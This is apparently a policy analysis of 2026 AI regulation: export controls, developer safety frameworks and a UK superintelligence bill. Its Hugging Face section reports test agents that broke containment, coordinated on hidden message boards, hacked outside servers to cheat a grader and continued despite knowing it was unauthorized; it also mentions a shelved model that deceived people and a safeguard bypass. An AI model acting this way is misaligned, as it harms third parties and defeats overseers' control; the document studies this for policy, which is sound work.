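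If those tests are right, this was a false alarm. The underlying model was very good at hacking, but the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. It also trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though the classifier also blocks ordinary programming requests more often.

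The earlier lead-time example assumed that a government takes 12 months to respond. Here it took three days, because the Commerce Department used existing powers against a single American company and left the joint review of the evidence until afterwards. So a government can act very fast if it acts before confirming the evidence, but it will then stop harmless systems more often. In this case it also cut off the people it most wanted to have the tool.

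Anthropic has since proposed scoring such bypasses on four criteria: how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they allow, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easily others could discover the method. Amazon's method would score low on the first. Regulators should be careful with that criterion, because as models with similar abilities spread, each new one adds less to what attackers already have while the total danger keeps rising.

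### Is using a model abroad an export?

Lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, call this the first known American use of export controls of this kind. Its legal basis was uncertain. American export rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 receive answers to their questions, without access to the model's weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

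The department could reply that access gives away the technology itself, because rivals can train their own models on a large number of Fable's answers, a practice called distillation. According to the essay, this argument probably wouldn't work, because the rules don't count handing over a finished program as this kind of export, even though people can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. The letter also cited a provision about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied to foreigners from all countries. On 23 June a company sued over the order.

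On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

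China's commerce ministry gives preventing misuse as one aim of its draft export rules, but a foreign criminal could still use a restricted Chinese model over the internet. The rules would do more to keep technology in China than to prevent misuse. Their most useful feature for controlling precursors may be the licence for open-source exports, because officials could examine a model before anyone published its weights. It is unclear whether they would refuse a licence on safety grounds.

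Neither government had settled on a stable regulatory system. Around the time Fable returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers, and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the rules for AI companies as ad hoc. Miotti, the campaigner for a ban, welcomed signs that Washington was taking AI seriously as a national security issue. But he argued that reviews and export controls treat AI as a weapon that people use, whereas a superintelligent system would act for itself. The next case involved some of that independent behaviour at a much lower level of ability.

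### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model, about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never intended to release. The same agents had also broken into OpenAI's own research infrastructure, which is the episode IFP mentions.

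In May, during training, agents that were supposed to work separately found that they could leave one another notes in an internal service for installing software. On 26 May, one of them used that service to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this, but the people who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant it was. They rebuilt the service, which also wiped the notes, and testing resumed, but by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

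The agents had to break into software as a test, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that got stuck looked for the answers on other companies' systems. At Hugging Face, they combined exposed login details with previously unknown flaws to run their own code on dozens of servers and obtain some private data. They then turned back to OpenAI's network and gained full control of a research cluster. An alarm alerted OpenAI's staff on 19 July, 54 days after the first unauthorized internet access.

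Hugging Face repaired its systems and found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

This case is hard to classify as only a dual-use skill or only a loss of control. OpenAI had set out to measure the skill, and a security firm would pay for it, but OpenAI hadn't asked the agents to use it against outsiders. Some agents wrote that their actions were probably unauthorized and continued anyway. One hesitated until another agent posted a go-ahead, which it accepted as permission. Others refused to take part. All of them would get the same score on a hacking test, so the score would be little help in working out which ones a developer could trust.

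In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, safeguards also reduced the model's tendency to attack infrastructure, in some cases more than a hundredfold. These safeguards were the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how customers' copies would behave, and it gives regulators another reason to test the models that companies run internally.

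This was a real loss of control, but people recovered from it. The agents depended on OpenAI's computers, so the company could end the tests and lock away the weights. The agents were also trying to cheat on an exam, which doesn't require lasting freedom. Most of them did so needlessly, because they already had the answer and wrongly believed the grader would demand more. By itself, the incident didn't bring a point of no return much closer. However, less than eight months after Alfour warned in Ottawa that hacking skill could let an AI break containment, agents had broken containment without any plan to escape.

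One useful measure is how long a breach lasts before anyone understands it. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' written reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. OpenAI says the current version of these monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. Requiring such monitoring for internal tests would barely affect useful products, so it makes sense even if incidents like this are rare.

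OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In Congress, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran cited the breach when they introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but it didn't meet Alexander's test for one, which is public fear on the scale of September 11.

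### Astra and the model that OpenAI held back

Meanwhile, OpenAI was preparing Astra, a model with stronger hacking abilities. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold. *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold* (Tarre, 2026) reports that OpenAI had put its earlier models one level lower, at High, and that it said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI tightened its security, tested its safeguards harder and released GPT-6 Astra in September with restricted access to its most advanced hacking functions.

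OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model deceived people more and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks. Nobody outside the company got to use it, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

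OpenAI sold a model after warning that it might be Critical for hacking, but withheld a later one because of how it behaved. The training pause after the Hugging Face breach also followed bad behaviour. When companies were worried only about a model's skill, they limited who could use it and added safeguards. That is a sensible way to handle a dual-use capability, because a skilled model can be very useful to defenders as long as it doesn't stray from its task, which would make it a danger to its own operator.

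It does rely heavily on alignment tests, though, and a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. OpenAI also set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. It had a commercial interest in release, which makes the shelving more impressive, but outsiders couldn't check whether a slightly better result would have been good enough for release.

### What the companies' own rules require

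Three leading developers have written policies that link capabilities to safeguards. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy, OpenAI's April 2025 framework and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

| Capability | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | No threshold | High and Critical | Critical capability level |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | High and Critical | Critical capability level |
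| Automated AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Separate levels for acceleration and full automation |
| Self-replication | No threshold of its own | Under study, no threshold | No level of its own |

Anthropic's column has a surprising gap. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a fourth threshold, for AI systems that could sabotage high-stakes work if misaligned, but none for the skill that made the company withhold Mythos. Withholding Mythos is the company's best-known restriction, and none of these thresholds called for it. The decision worked in April, but a company can reverse such a decision as easily as it made it.

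OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also requires them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release the model. The framework doesn't prohibit Critical models, and it requires a halt only if the company judges its safeguards inadequate. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that self-replication has no threshold because it belongs to a group of risks that OpenAI is still learning how to assess.

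In August, as models approached or reached the Critical level, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Most of its thresholds dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). A rule is a weak constraint if the company that wrote it can rewrite it just as it begins to apply, though there are good reasons to revise untested rules, and OpenAI was adding monitoring at the same time.

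Google DeepMind asks for a documented argument that the risks are acceptable before it releases a model that reaches one of its capability levels. For automated research, it extends this review to large-scale internal use. The Hugging Face incident is a strong reason to do the same for hacking, since the model responsible was never going to be released.

Anthropic's first policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The new version promises less, and separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best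 models.

The clearest remaining promise to delay is Anthropic's. It applies when the company has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its automated research threshold and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic said in November that it had met that threshold, but it can hardly have clear evidence that it is alone, because OpenAI is selling models of similar strength. The promise therefore binds Anthropic least when competitors are close, which is when a halt would be hardest to arrange by other means. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. It also recommends that outside bodies judge whether developers have made an adequate case for safety.

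### Restriction or resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should put less effort into restricting AI and more into withstanding the harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* published their original case for resilience, meaning the capacity of a society to absorb damage and adapt. In 2026 they applied it to hacking and biological weapons in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*

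They argue that keeping dangerous AI out of the wrong hands, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons, relies on a single barrier. AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, and openly available models are only months behind the best. To keep capabilities from spreading, a government would have to control open releases, then access to companies' models and perhaps the movement of researchers. A single discovery that made training cheap could still defeat these controls, leaving a society that had relied on them badly prepared.

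Kapoor and Narayanan call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on feared rather than demonstrated harm, burdens people who aren't responsible for it, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The June export order did all three. They are much less concerned about voluntary tests before release, which could give defenders time to prepare, and they accept that limiting access to advanced models may help in the short run.

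Their main historical example is the fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of inputs to find ones that break it. Fuzzers have long been far better than people at this, and anyone can download one. They have helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders know their own systems and have better access to them. But a fuzzer only finds inputs that break the software, and a person still has to turn those into an attack. The agents that entered Hugging Face carried out the whole attack over several days, so attackers may gain more from AI than they did from fuzzers.

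*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to the original essay, disputes, among other things, the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. This objection matters more for jobs than for hacking, because Kapoor and Narayanan agree that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt a new tool. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether defenders can strengthen their systems quickly enough.

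The figures from Glasswing suggest that maintainers often can't fix flaws before a restriction stops working, but that money would help. At their early pace, they would need about two years to fix the 1,596 flaws. If they worked four times as fast, perhaps because someone paid for more people, they could fix nearly all of them in six months, about as long as a restriction might hold before open models catch up. This is a rough calculation, and new scans will find new flaws. Still, restricted access and resilience seem to be parts of the same policy, because early access is worth much more to a hospital or a small software project if somebody also pays for the repairs.

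Biology also has defences that could be strengthened. Kapoor and Narayanan want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials, which would help against attackers whether or not they used AI. Automated AI research is different, because a developer that uses its own chips to build a stronger model doesn't have to get past anyone's defences.

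## The UK bill that treats each kind of precursor differently

The UK's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill would require monitoring of computing power, restrict dangerous AI capabilities and ban automated AI research. It includes much of what Alfour proposed in Ottawa. ControlAI, the campaign group he helped to found, drafted the bill with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to the group's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced it in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026.

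The bill is not law and probably never will be. Sobel proposed it under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP outside the government make a short case for a new law, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Bills from individual MPs very rarely pass because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The second reading, the first full debate on a bill, was due on Friday 13 November. UK Parliament's *What's on* (2026) lists four other bills ahead of Sobel's that day, so MPs may not have reached it.

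A bill at this stage has a title and a summary but may have no full text, according to Parallel Parliament, a website that tracks legislation. The detailed provisions are in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft from May 2026. The definition of superintelligence that Pinsent Masons quoted after Sobel's speech differs from this draft only in using "capability" instead of "capabilities". The central definition therefore seems almost unchanged, though ControlAI may have revised other parts between May and September.

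### A definition based on power

Section 3 of the British draft covers an AI system that "can cause serious damage" to British security through its ability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert or render ineffective the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. This test is based on the system's power, whereas most definitions of superintelligence, including the one in Sanders and Casar's American bill, compare AI with human intelligence.

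Under this definition, a court doesn't have to decide whether a machine outthinks people at essentially every task. The word "can" means the definition also covers a system that has never harmed anyone. But it doesn't match the ordinary meaning of superintelligence, because a program that could only disable military networks might qualify. The four listed authorities also don't include Parliament or the courts, so an AI that manipulated MPs or judges would count only if it also undermined one of those four.

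Sobel defined superintelligence differently in an amendment he proposed to a cybersecurity bill. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, a system would count as superintelligent only if it could compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability. A cyberweapon that never disobeys its operator could meet the definition in section 3 but not the amendment's.

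Neither definition is easy to apply in advance. Nobody can safely test whether a model could defeat the police, and by the time the answer is obvious, it may be too late to prosecute anyone. Most of the law's effect would therefore come from its rules on precursors.

### Compute, skills and accelerants

ControlAI's draft puts the Home Secretary in charge of these rules. A precursor resource is a measurable, essential input to developing superintelligence, and the Home Secretary must list compute as one. The draft defines compute as capacity on chips and systems meant mainly for AI, which excludes ordinary office computers.

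The Home Secretary could then choose which compute providers to regulate, giving priority to those with a large share of the national supply. Regulated providers would have to record who their customers are, how much compute each one gets and, as far as they know, what it is for. They would also send the government regular figures on their total capacity. Any provider, regulated or not, would have to report a suspicion that someone is using its compute to commit an offence under the Act.

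These rules don't cap how much compute a customer can buy, which is appropriate because compute has so many legitimate uses. However, officials would learn least about the most important companies, because a developer that trains models in its own data centre may have no customers to list. Officials would know its total capacity but little about how it was using it.

Precursor skills are capabilities of an AI system. The Home Secretary must list four:

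- Hacking, meaning the ability to gain unauthorised access to computer systems.
- Manipulation, meaning the ability to get people to do things that would foreseeably cause serious harm or endanger the public. Expression that human rights law protects is exempt.
- Acquiring money, meaning the ability to obtain or control enough of it to pay for infrastructure, services or staff.
- High-risk technology, meaning the ability to design, make, modify or procure technology that poses a substantial risk, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

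For each skill, the system must be able to act independently, with people contributing only formalities, or resources and labour that the system directs. A model that can only help a person who stays in charge of the work doesn't count as having the skill, however much it helps. This excludes much of the risk that the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues examined. But the high-risk category also includes vehicles and robots capable of causing physical harm, which, read literally, could cover an AI able to design a delivery van by itself.

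Self-replication is not on the list, although Sobel's speech mentioned it and it affects people's ability to undo a mistake more directly than hacking does. The list does include two of its components, hacking and acquiring money. The Home Secretary could add self-replication later with the approval of both Houses of Parliament.

The third class, accelerants, consists of scientific or technological objectives that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or more feasible if someone achieved them. The draft requires the Home Secretary to list automated AI research as an accelerant. This research includes choosing hypotheses, designing and training models, generating training data, managing whole research projects and designing AI chips. The work counts only if an AI system does it to a substantial extent and with "material autonomy", which depends on whether a person approves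 each stage.

The draft bill restricts a skill because improvement in it indicates that superintelligence is near, and bans an accelerant because achieving it would help bring superintelligence about. But suppressing a skill can make it useless as a warning sign. If developers had to prevent their models from learning to hack, a low hacking score would no longer be good evidence that a model was far from superintelligence.

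ControlAI has a reasonable answer to this. Under section 3, a system is dangerous because it can overpower the state, which it would probably do by hacking and manipulation. Removing those skills might therefore make it less dangerous as well as harder to assess. But a regulator that restricted them would need another way to judge how close superintelligence was, such as the share of AI research that AI does.

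### Penalties and emergency powers

The penalties in ControlAI's draft differ enormously between the three classes.

| Offence or failure | Sections | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| A compute provider fails to keep records or send reports | 12, 21 | A civil penalty in proportion to the failure, with no stated maximum |
| A developer fails to take the required precautions on skills | 13, 20 | A fine of a fixed amount or a percentage of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The Home Secretary sets both. |
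| Someone conceals information by lying or destroying records | 19 | 2 years in prison, a fine or both |
| Someone obstructs an inspector, or ignores a suspension notice or an emergency direction | 30 | 2 years in prison, a fine or both |
| Someone automates AI research | 14, 18 | The same as for developing superintelligence |
| Someone develops superintelligence, facilitates its development, deploys it or operates it | 7, 9, 17 | For individuals, life in prison. For companies, £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines if the offence continues. |

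A company with an annual turnover of £1 billion could be fined £100 million for the most serious offences, plus up to about £137,000 for each day the offence continued. A start-up with a turnover of £2 million could be fined £18 million. The court must also order the project's models, data and equipment to be destroyed, unless investigators need them.

Life imprisonment is the maximum sentence. A judge would have to consider how senior the offender was, what they did to reduce the risk and whether they cooperated. Junior staff could also be liable, because anyone who takes part in a company's offence counts as having committed it unless they can show that they didn't intend to, couldn't reasonably have known and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. The government would have six months to set up schemes for reporting accidents and protecting whistleblowers, to encourage people to come forward.

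The draft also has some errors. Section 20 sets the fine for an offence under section 13(7), but that subsection covers how often the government must review a document, and the offence is in section 13(9). Read literally, section 20 would impose no fine on a developer that ignored the precautions. Parliament could easily correct this, and a court might treat the reference as meaning section 13(9).

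Under the bill, inspectors could enter business premises and test any AI system there without letting the company watch or record the test. Secrecy helps because a developer that has seen a test can train its next model to pass it. If continuing an activity could contribute to superintelligence, the Home Secretary could also issue a suspension notice on the reasonable belief that someone has broken the law or is likely to.

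The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction if a listed skill had reached, or was approaching, a level that poses a material risk to national security, even if no one had broken the law. The direction could order a developer or operator to stop an activity or switch off equipment for up to six months. To renew it, the Home Secretary would have to review the risk and give Parliament reasons. Each time, the Home Secretary would have to consider how severe and imminent the risk is, how the order would affect lawful work, and whether a milder measure would be enough.

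This power suits dual-use skills better than anything else in the draft, because it depends on how dangerous a system has become and takes its lawful uses into account. In the American dispute over Fable 5, officials relied on export rules that may not have covered the model. A British minister with this power would have had clear authority and would have had to state the evidence. But the draft requires no outside check before an order takes effect, so it wouldn't prevent a false alarm.

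The government would also have to write plans for the approach or arrival of superintelligence and rehearse them every six months. This may be among the draft's most useful requirements, even though it forbids nothing, because a government that can respond faster can set a higher trigger for acting.

### A useful skill and a life sentence

The main problem in ControlAI's draft is in section 7(1), which makes it an offence to engage intentionally in activities designed to develop superintelligence or to facilitate its development. Under section 7(2)(a), facilitation includes anything "designed to produce a material improvement in an ASI precursor skill". A developer who deliberately makes a model better at hacking would therefore count as facilitating the development of superintelligence, even if the developer does not want to build it.

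The offence doesn't require the system to reach any minimum level of skill. An improvement is material if an expert would consider it a meaningful increase in that system's ability, however weak the system was to begin with. A student who trained a small model to solve 10% of a set of hacking exercises instead of 2% might be committing the offence, even though many existing models could solve nearly all of them.

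Section 7(3) removes the defences a legitimate developer would try first: that the work was meant to produce "benefits of any kind", that the developer followed a voluntary safety code, or that the work was an adjunct to research for other purposes. Chemical weapons law does nearly the opposite, since a permitted purpose can make it lawful to hold a toxic chemical.

ControlAI is so strict because a defence of good intentions could excuse the people the law is meant to stop. Every AI company can point to benefits, and one racing towards superintelligence would say, perhaps sincerely, that it hoped to cure cancer. But the argument applies better to building superintelligence than to improving a single skill, which many people do for unrelated reasons.

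Section 13 regulates the same skills much less strictly. The Home Secretary must prescribe precautions for developers to take against material improvements in them. These must include filtering training data, avoiding training that rewards the listed skills, and managing other abilities that could transfer to them. Filtering works poorly for hacking because it builds on ordinary programming. The requirement to manage transferable abilities accounts for this, but a developer might be able to comply only by making its model worse at programming.

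The bill limits what the Home Secretary could demand. Before making the rules, the government must publish its threat models, explain how each precaution would reduce the risk, and give evidence that the rules go no further than the threats require. It must review that assessment at least every six months. The burden on each developer must also be proportionate to the risk that its work will materially improve a listed skill.

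The most sensible way to reconcile the two sections is to read section 13 as covering developers whose models might become better at hacking as a side effect, and section 7 as covering developers who intend that result. On this reading, the proportionality duties protect only the first group. Even for them, the draft weighs the burden against the risk without mentioning how useful the skill might be to, for example, a hospital's security team.

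A court might interpret section 7 narrowly because the penalty is so severe, and prosecutors might leave security firms alone, but few companies would want to rely on that. It would be better for Parliament to limit section 7(2)(a) to systems above a stated level of skill, or to exempt licensed defensive work. It could then keep the life sentence for people trying to build superintelligence without threatening people who work on network security.

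### Three invented cases

Suppose a firm trains a model to find flaws in its customers' software. Many of the flaws the model reports don't exist, so the firm starts rewarding it for writing a working attack, which proves that a flaw is real. The firm has now designed its training to make the model better at breaking into systems.

The draft bill applies to what the model could do, even if the customers have agreed to these tests, and a model that can break into a willing customer's network can probably break into others. Having engineers supervise every test is no defence if the model could act without them. The benefit to the customers is no defence either. The engineers could face life in prison, and the maximum fine for the firm would be at least £18 million.

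If the firm had only trained the model to point out suspicious code, it could argue that it never aimed to improve hacking. It would still have to follow the precautions in section 13, because the ability to find flaws transfers easily to hacking. So whether the model demonstrates a flaw or only describes it could determine whether the law imposes a regulatory duty or a possible life sentence. Demonstrations are valuable to defenders because overworked maintainers have little time for reports that may be wrong.

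The firm could avoid much of this by renting an American model that is already good at hacking. Section 38 exempts activities that take place wholly outside the United Kingdom, and using a model is an offence only if the model is superintelligent. British defenders and criminals could both still use foreign models with this skill, and the ban would mostly affect where developers develop it.

Government testers could have a similar problem, because this part of the draft also applies to the state and the draft has no exemption for them. To find out what a model is capable of, AISI's testers may improve the prompts and software around it, which arguably means deliberately making the system better at hacking.

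In the second case, a biotechnology company trains a model to design vaccines against fast-changing viruses. The model has to predict how a virus might evade the immune system, an ability someone could misuse. Vaccine design isn't a listed skill, so the company commits the intentional offence only if it is trying to improve weapons design.

The vaccine developer does have to take the precautions in section 13. It could filter out weapons-related material that its vaccines don't need and limit who can use the model, but removing everything about how viruses change would make the model useless. The proportionality rule should help, since a narrow model that only proposes vaccine candidates needs fewer precautions than one that can plan and order its own experiments.

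If the company ignored the precautions, it could face more than a fine, because recklessly facilitating superintelligence carries a life sentence. The draft treats the failure as enough to show reckless disregard if it is connected to the risk, unless there is evidence to the contrary. The draft also presumes a substantial risk if the model turns out to be materially better at a listed skill, even when the company has complied. But prosecutors would have to show that a reasonable developer with the same knowledge would have acted differently. The ban on pleading good intentions applies only to the intentional offence, so in a recklessness case a court could consider the vaccine's benefits.

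A careful company would therefore probably be safe. Oddly, a biosecurity failure could lead to a conviction for facilitating superintelligence, even though knowing how to make a pathogen does little to advance AI. A separate biosecurity law would fit this company better.

The third case is a laboratory where AI agents study new ways to train models. The agents propose hypotheses, write code, run experiments and recommend what to do next, and a member of staff approves the plan before each stage. Under section 6, an agent has material autonomy only if it influences the objectives or methods and nobody has specified or approved them before each material stage. The approvals therefore keep the laboratory outside the ban. Letting the agents choose and run experiments over a weekend without approval could carry a life sentence.

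A person can approve an AI agent's work with very little review. If the agents submit 200 plans in an eight-hour day and one person reviews them all, each plan gets an average of 2.4 minutes. When deciding whether a system has a listed skill, ControlAI's draft disregards human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its definition of automated research has no such wording. The draft also doesn't define a material stage, so a laboratory might treat three months of work as a single stage and approve it once. Parliament could fix the first gap by adding the same wording to the definition, and the second by limiting how much compute or time one approval can cover.

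Weak approvals still have some value, because a person has to be present and can refuse. But they would do little to reduce the danger of research moving faster than anyone can follow, which is the reason for the ban.

The ban is also too broad for small-scale work because it sets no minimum amount of compute. Like the red line that scientists proposed in 2024, it could apply to a bank whose coding agent retrains a fraud detector. It covers research on making AI safer too. A court could exclude some trivial cases because the bill requires that AI do the work "to a substantial extent", but a threshold for compute or capability would be clearer.

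### Supporters, critics and the government

The idea behind the bill has considerable support in Parliament. Stan reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back it. Fortune (2026) counted more than 125 lawmakers who support ControlAI's broader campaign to have superintelligence recognised as a security threat, which is easier to agree to than specific criminal offences.

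Sobel told the Commons that a superintelligent system would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", according to Pinsent Masons. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued for preventing superintelligence with a comparison to the first nuclear test. Some of the scientists involved in the test worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and went ahead only after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. According to the commentary, leading AI scientists can offer no such reassurance and know of no way to control AI more intelligent than people. One could accept this argument and still think that section 7 goes too far.

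Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by Sanders and Casar's own account, AI already in use has the traits that their American bill is meant to ban. This objection applies more to the British bill's rules on skills than to its definition of superintelligence. Companies already train and sell models that are very good at hacking, but nobody thinks that a chatbot on sale today could neutralise the armed forces.

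At an event in Parliament the day before Sobel introduced the bill, speakers called for a different kind of regulation, with licences for advanced AI and a legal basis for AISI's work, according to Figueiredo's *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (2026). A licence would deal with the security firm more sensibly than section 7 does, because officials could check the firm's purpose and precautions before it began training.

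The government declined to support the bill, calling it the wrong approach, but said it was exploring narrower measures against national security risks (Figueiredo, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, 2026). The day before the bill, AI minister Narayan acknowledged to Parliament that AI agents had taken consequential actions beyond what their operators intended, in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026).

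Later that month, a written answer in UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) restated the government's general policy that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Carole Piovesan recommended something similar in Ottawa. Neither approach covers unreleased models, because they have no point of use. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased model.

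The government also rejected an emergency kill switch in September. It argued, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere. This objection also applies to a British ban on training, which is why the bill would also oblige ministers to seek an international agreement. The objection applies less to an emergency inside a British data centre, where switching off the machines might contain the problem even if other countries did nothing.

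On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went further and rejected calls for any new law to slow or regulate frontier AI. He feared Britain could lose access to the most advanced models and said the law should not require independent testing before release, according to Constantin's *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* (2026). Labour MP Liam Byrne replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

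Reynolds's argument is stronger against compulsory testing than against Sobel's ban. An American company could respond to a testing law by launching its models in Britain late or not at all. The ban on development would not affect most of the company's sales, though it might worry about inspections and emergency directions. The ban would have a larger effect on companies that develop AI in Britain, such as Google DeepMind in London, and they might move their research abroad.

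Constantin adds that officials fear a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American models. Losing that access would weaken the bill's own rules, because the Home Secretary would need evidence about the latest models to prescribe precautions or issue an emergency direction, and AISI gets much of that evidence through voluntary cooperation. Inspectors could compel access to systems in Britain, but probably not to a new model that exists only on servers in the United States.

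## Other ways to draw the legal line, and who has to act together

ControlAI's British bill combines three kinds of rule. It defines superintelligence by an outcome, the power to defeat the state. Its list of skills concerns what an AI system can do, and its reporting duties concern compute, an input to building one. Other proposals rely mainly on one kind of rule, and the choice affects how early a law applies and how many harmless systems it covers.

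### Banning an outcome

Campaigners sometimes call for a ban on artificial general intelligence, which they define as anything AI companies develop that could lead to human extinction. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* (2025), Katalina, a lawyer who has worked for multinational technology companies, argued that a rule defined by a catastrophe can't take effect until the catastrophe has happened, and that extinction would leave nobody to enforce it.

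This is too strong as a general claim about law, since drunk driving is an offence even when nobody gets hurt. But a police officer can measure the alcohol in a driver's breath, whereas a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that a particular model could end humanity, and experts disagree about that. An AI law needs a test based on something similarly measurable. Katalina points out that European regulators can already fine a company for poor data security before anyone steals the data, and that supplying restricted software without a licence is an offence in the United States whatever the supplier intended.

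She also worries about penalties. The EU's AI Act prohibits some uses of AI, such as social scoring, but it relies mainly on fines and doesn't stop a company from building such a system for itself. If a ban on general AI followed this model, companies could treat it as multinationals treat tax law, staying within the wording while avoiding, in her illustrative figure, 80% of what the law was meant to achieve. Campaigners aren't relying on fines alone, since the British bill and its American counterpart both propose long prison sentences.

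Katalina takes nuclear arms control as her model, which she describes as banning specific things: 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, nuclear tests with any explosive yield, and missiles that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. For AI, she gives as examples the ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale or deceive systematically.

The nuclear figures are real, but most aren't bans. The 8 kg and 25 kg are what the International Atomic Energy Agency calls "significant quantities", roughly the amounts from which someone might be able to make a bomb. (The 25 kg counts only the uranium-235 in the enriched material.) Inspectors use them to plan their checks, and a country may own far more under inspection. The missile figures come from voluntary export guidelines, and the test ban comes from a 1996 treaty that has never taken effect. The closest equivalent for AI would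 therefore be a capability level that triggers inspections, which suits dual-use precursors better than a prohibition does.

One reader of Katalina's essay doubted that many people propose outcome bans, since most proposals they had seen limit compute or chips. Katalina conceded that her claim was too broad and applied mainly to campaigning. Another reader argued that nobody knows where the dangerous line is, so a law should start with a definition that is obviously too wide, then narrow it as knowledge improves. Waiting for precision, this reader said, would let the AI industry grow more powerful and society grow more dependent on it. Katalina agreed that governments can't wait for a perfect definition.

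Katalina thought America's former ban on assault weapons showed the value of detail, because it listed particular guns, features, and magazines holding more than 10 rounds. A critic replied that many of the listed features only made a gun look military, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal, so a precise definition can still miss the danger. The critic wanted American and Chinese leaders to list forbidden activities and add a rule against any new way of building superintelligence.

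Katalina thought this open-ended ban would fail because company lawyers would look for a way around whatever was written down. People who worked on the EU's voluntary code for AI models had told her that drafts kept getting weaker after comments from the companies expected to sign. But a law can include both a specific list and a general ban. The list would handle ordinary cases, and the general ban would give officials a legal basis for acting against a method nobody had thought of.

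### Banning a capability

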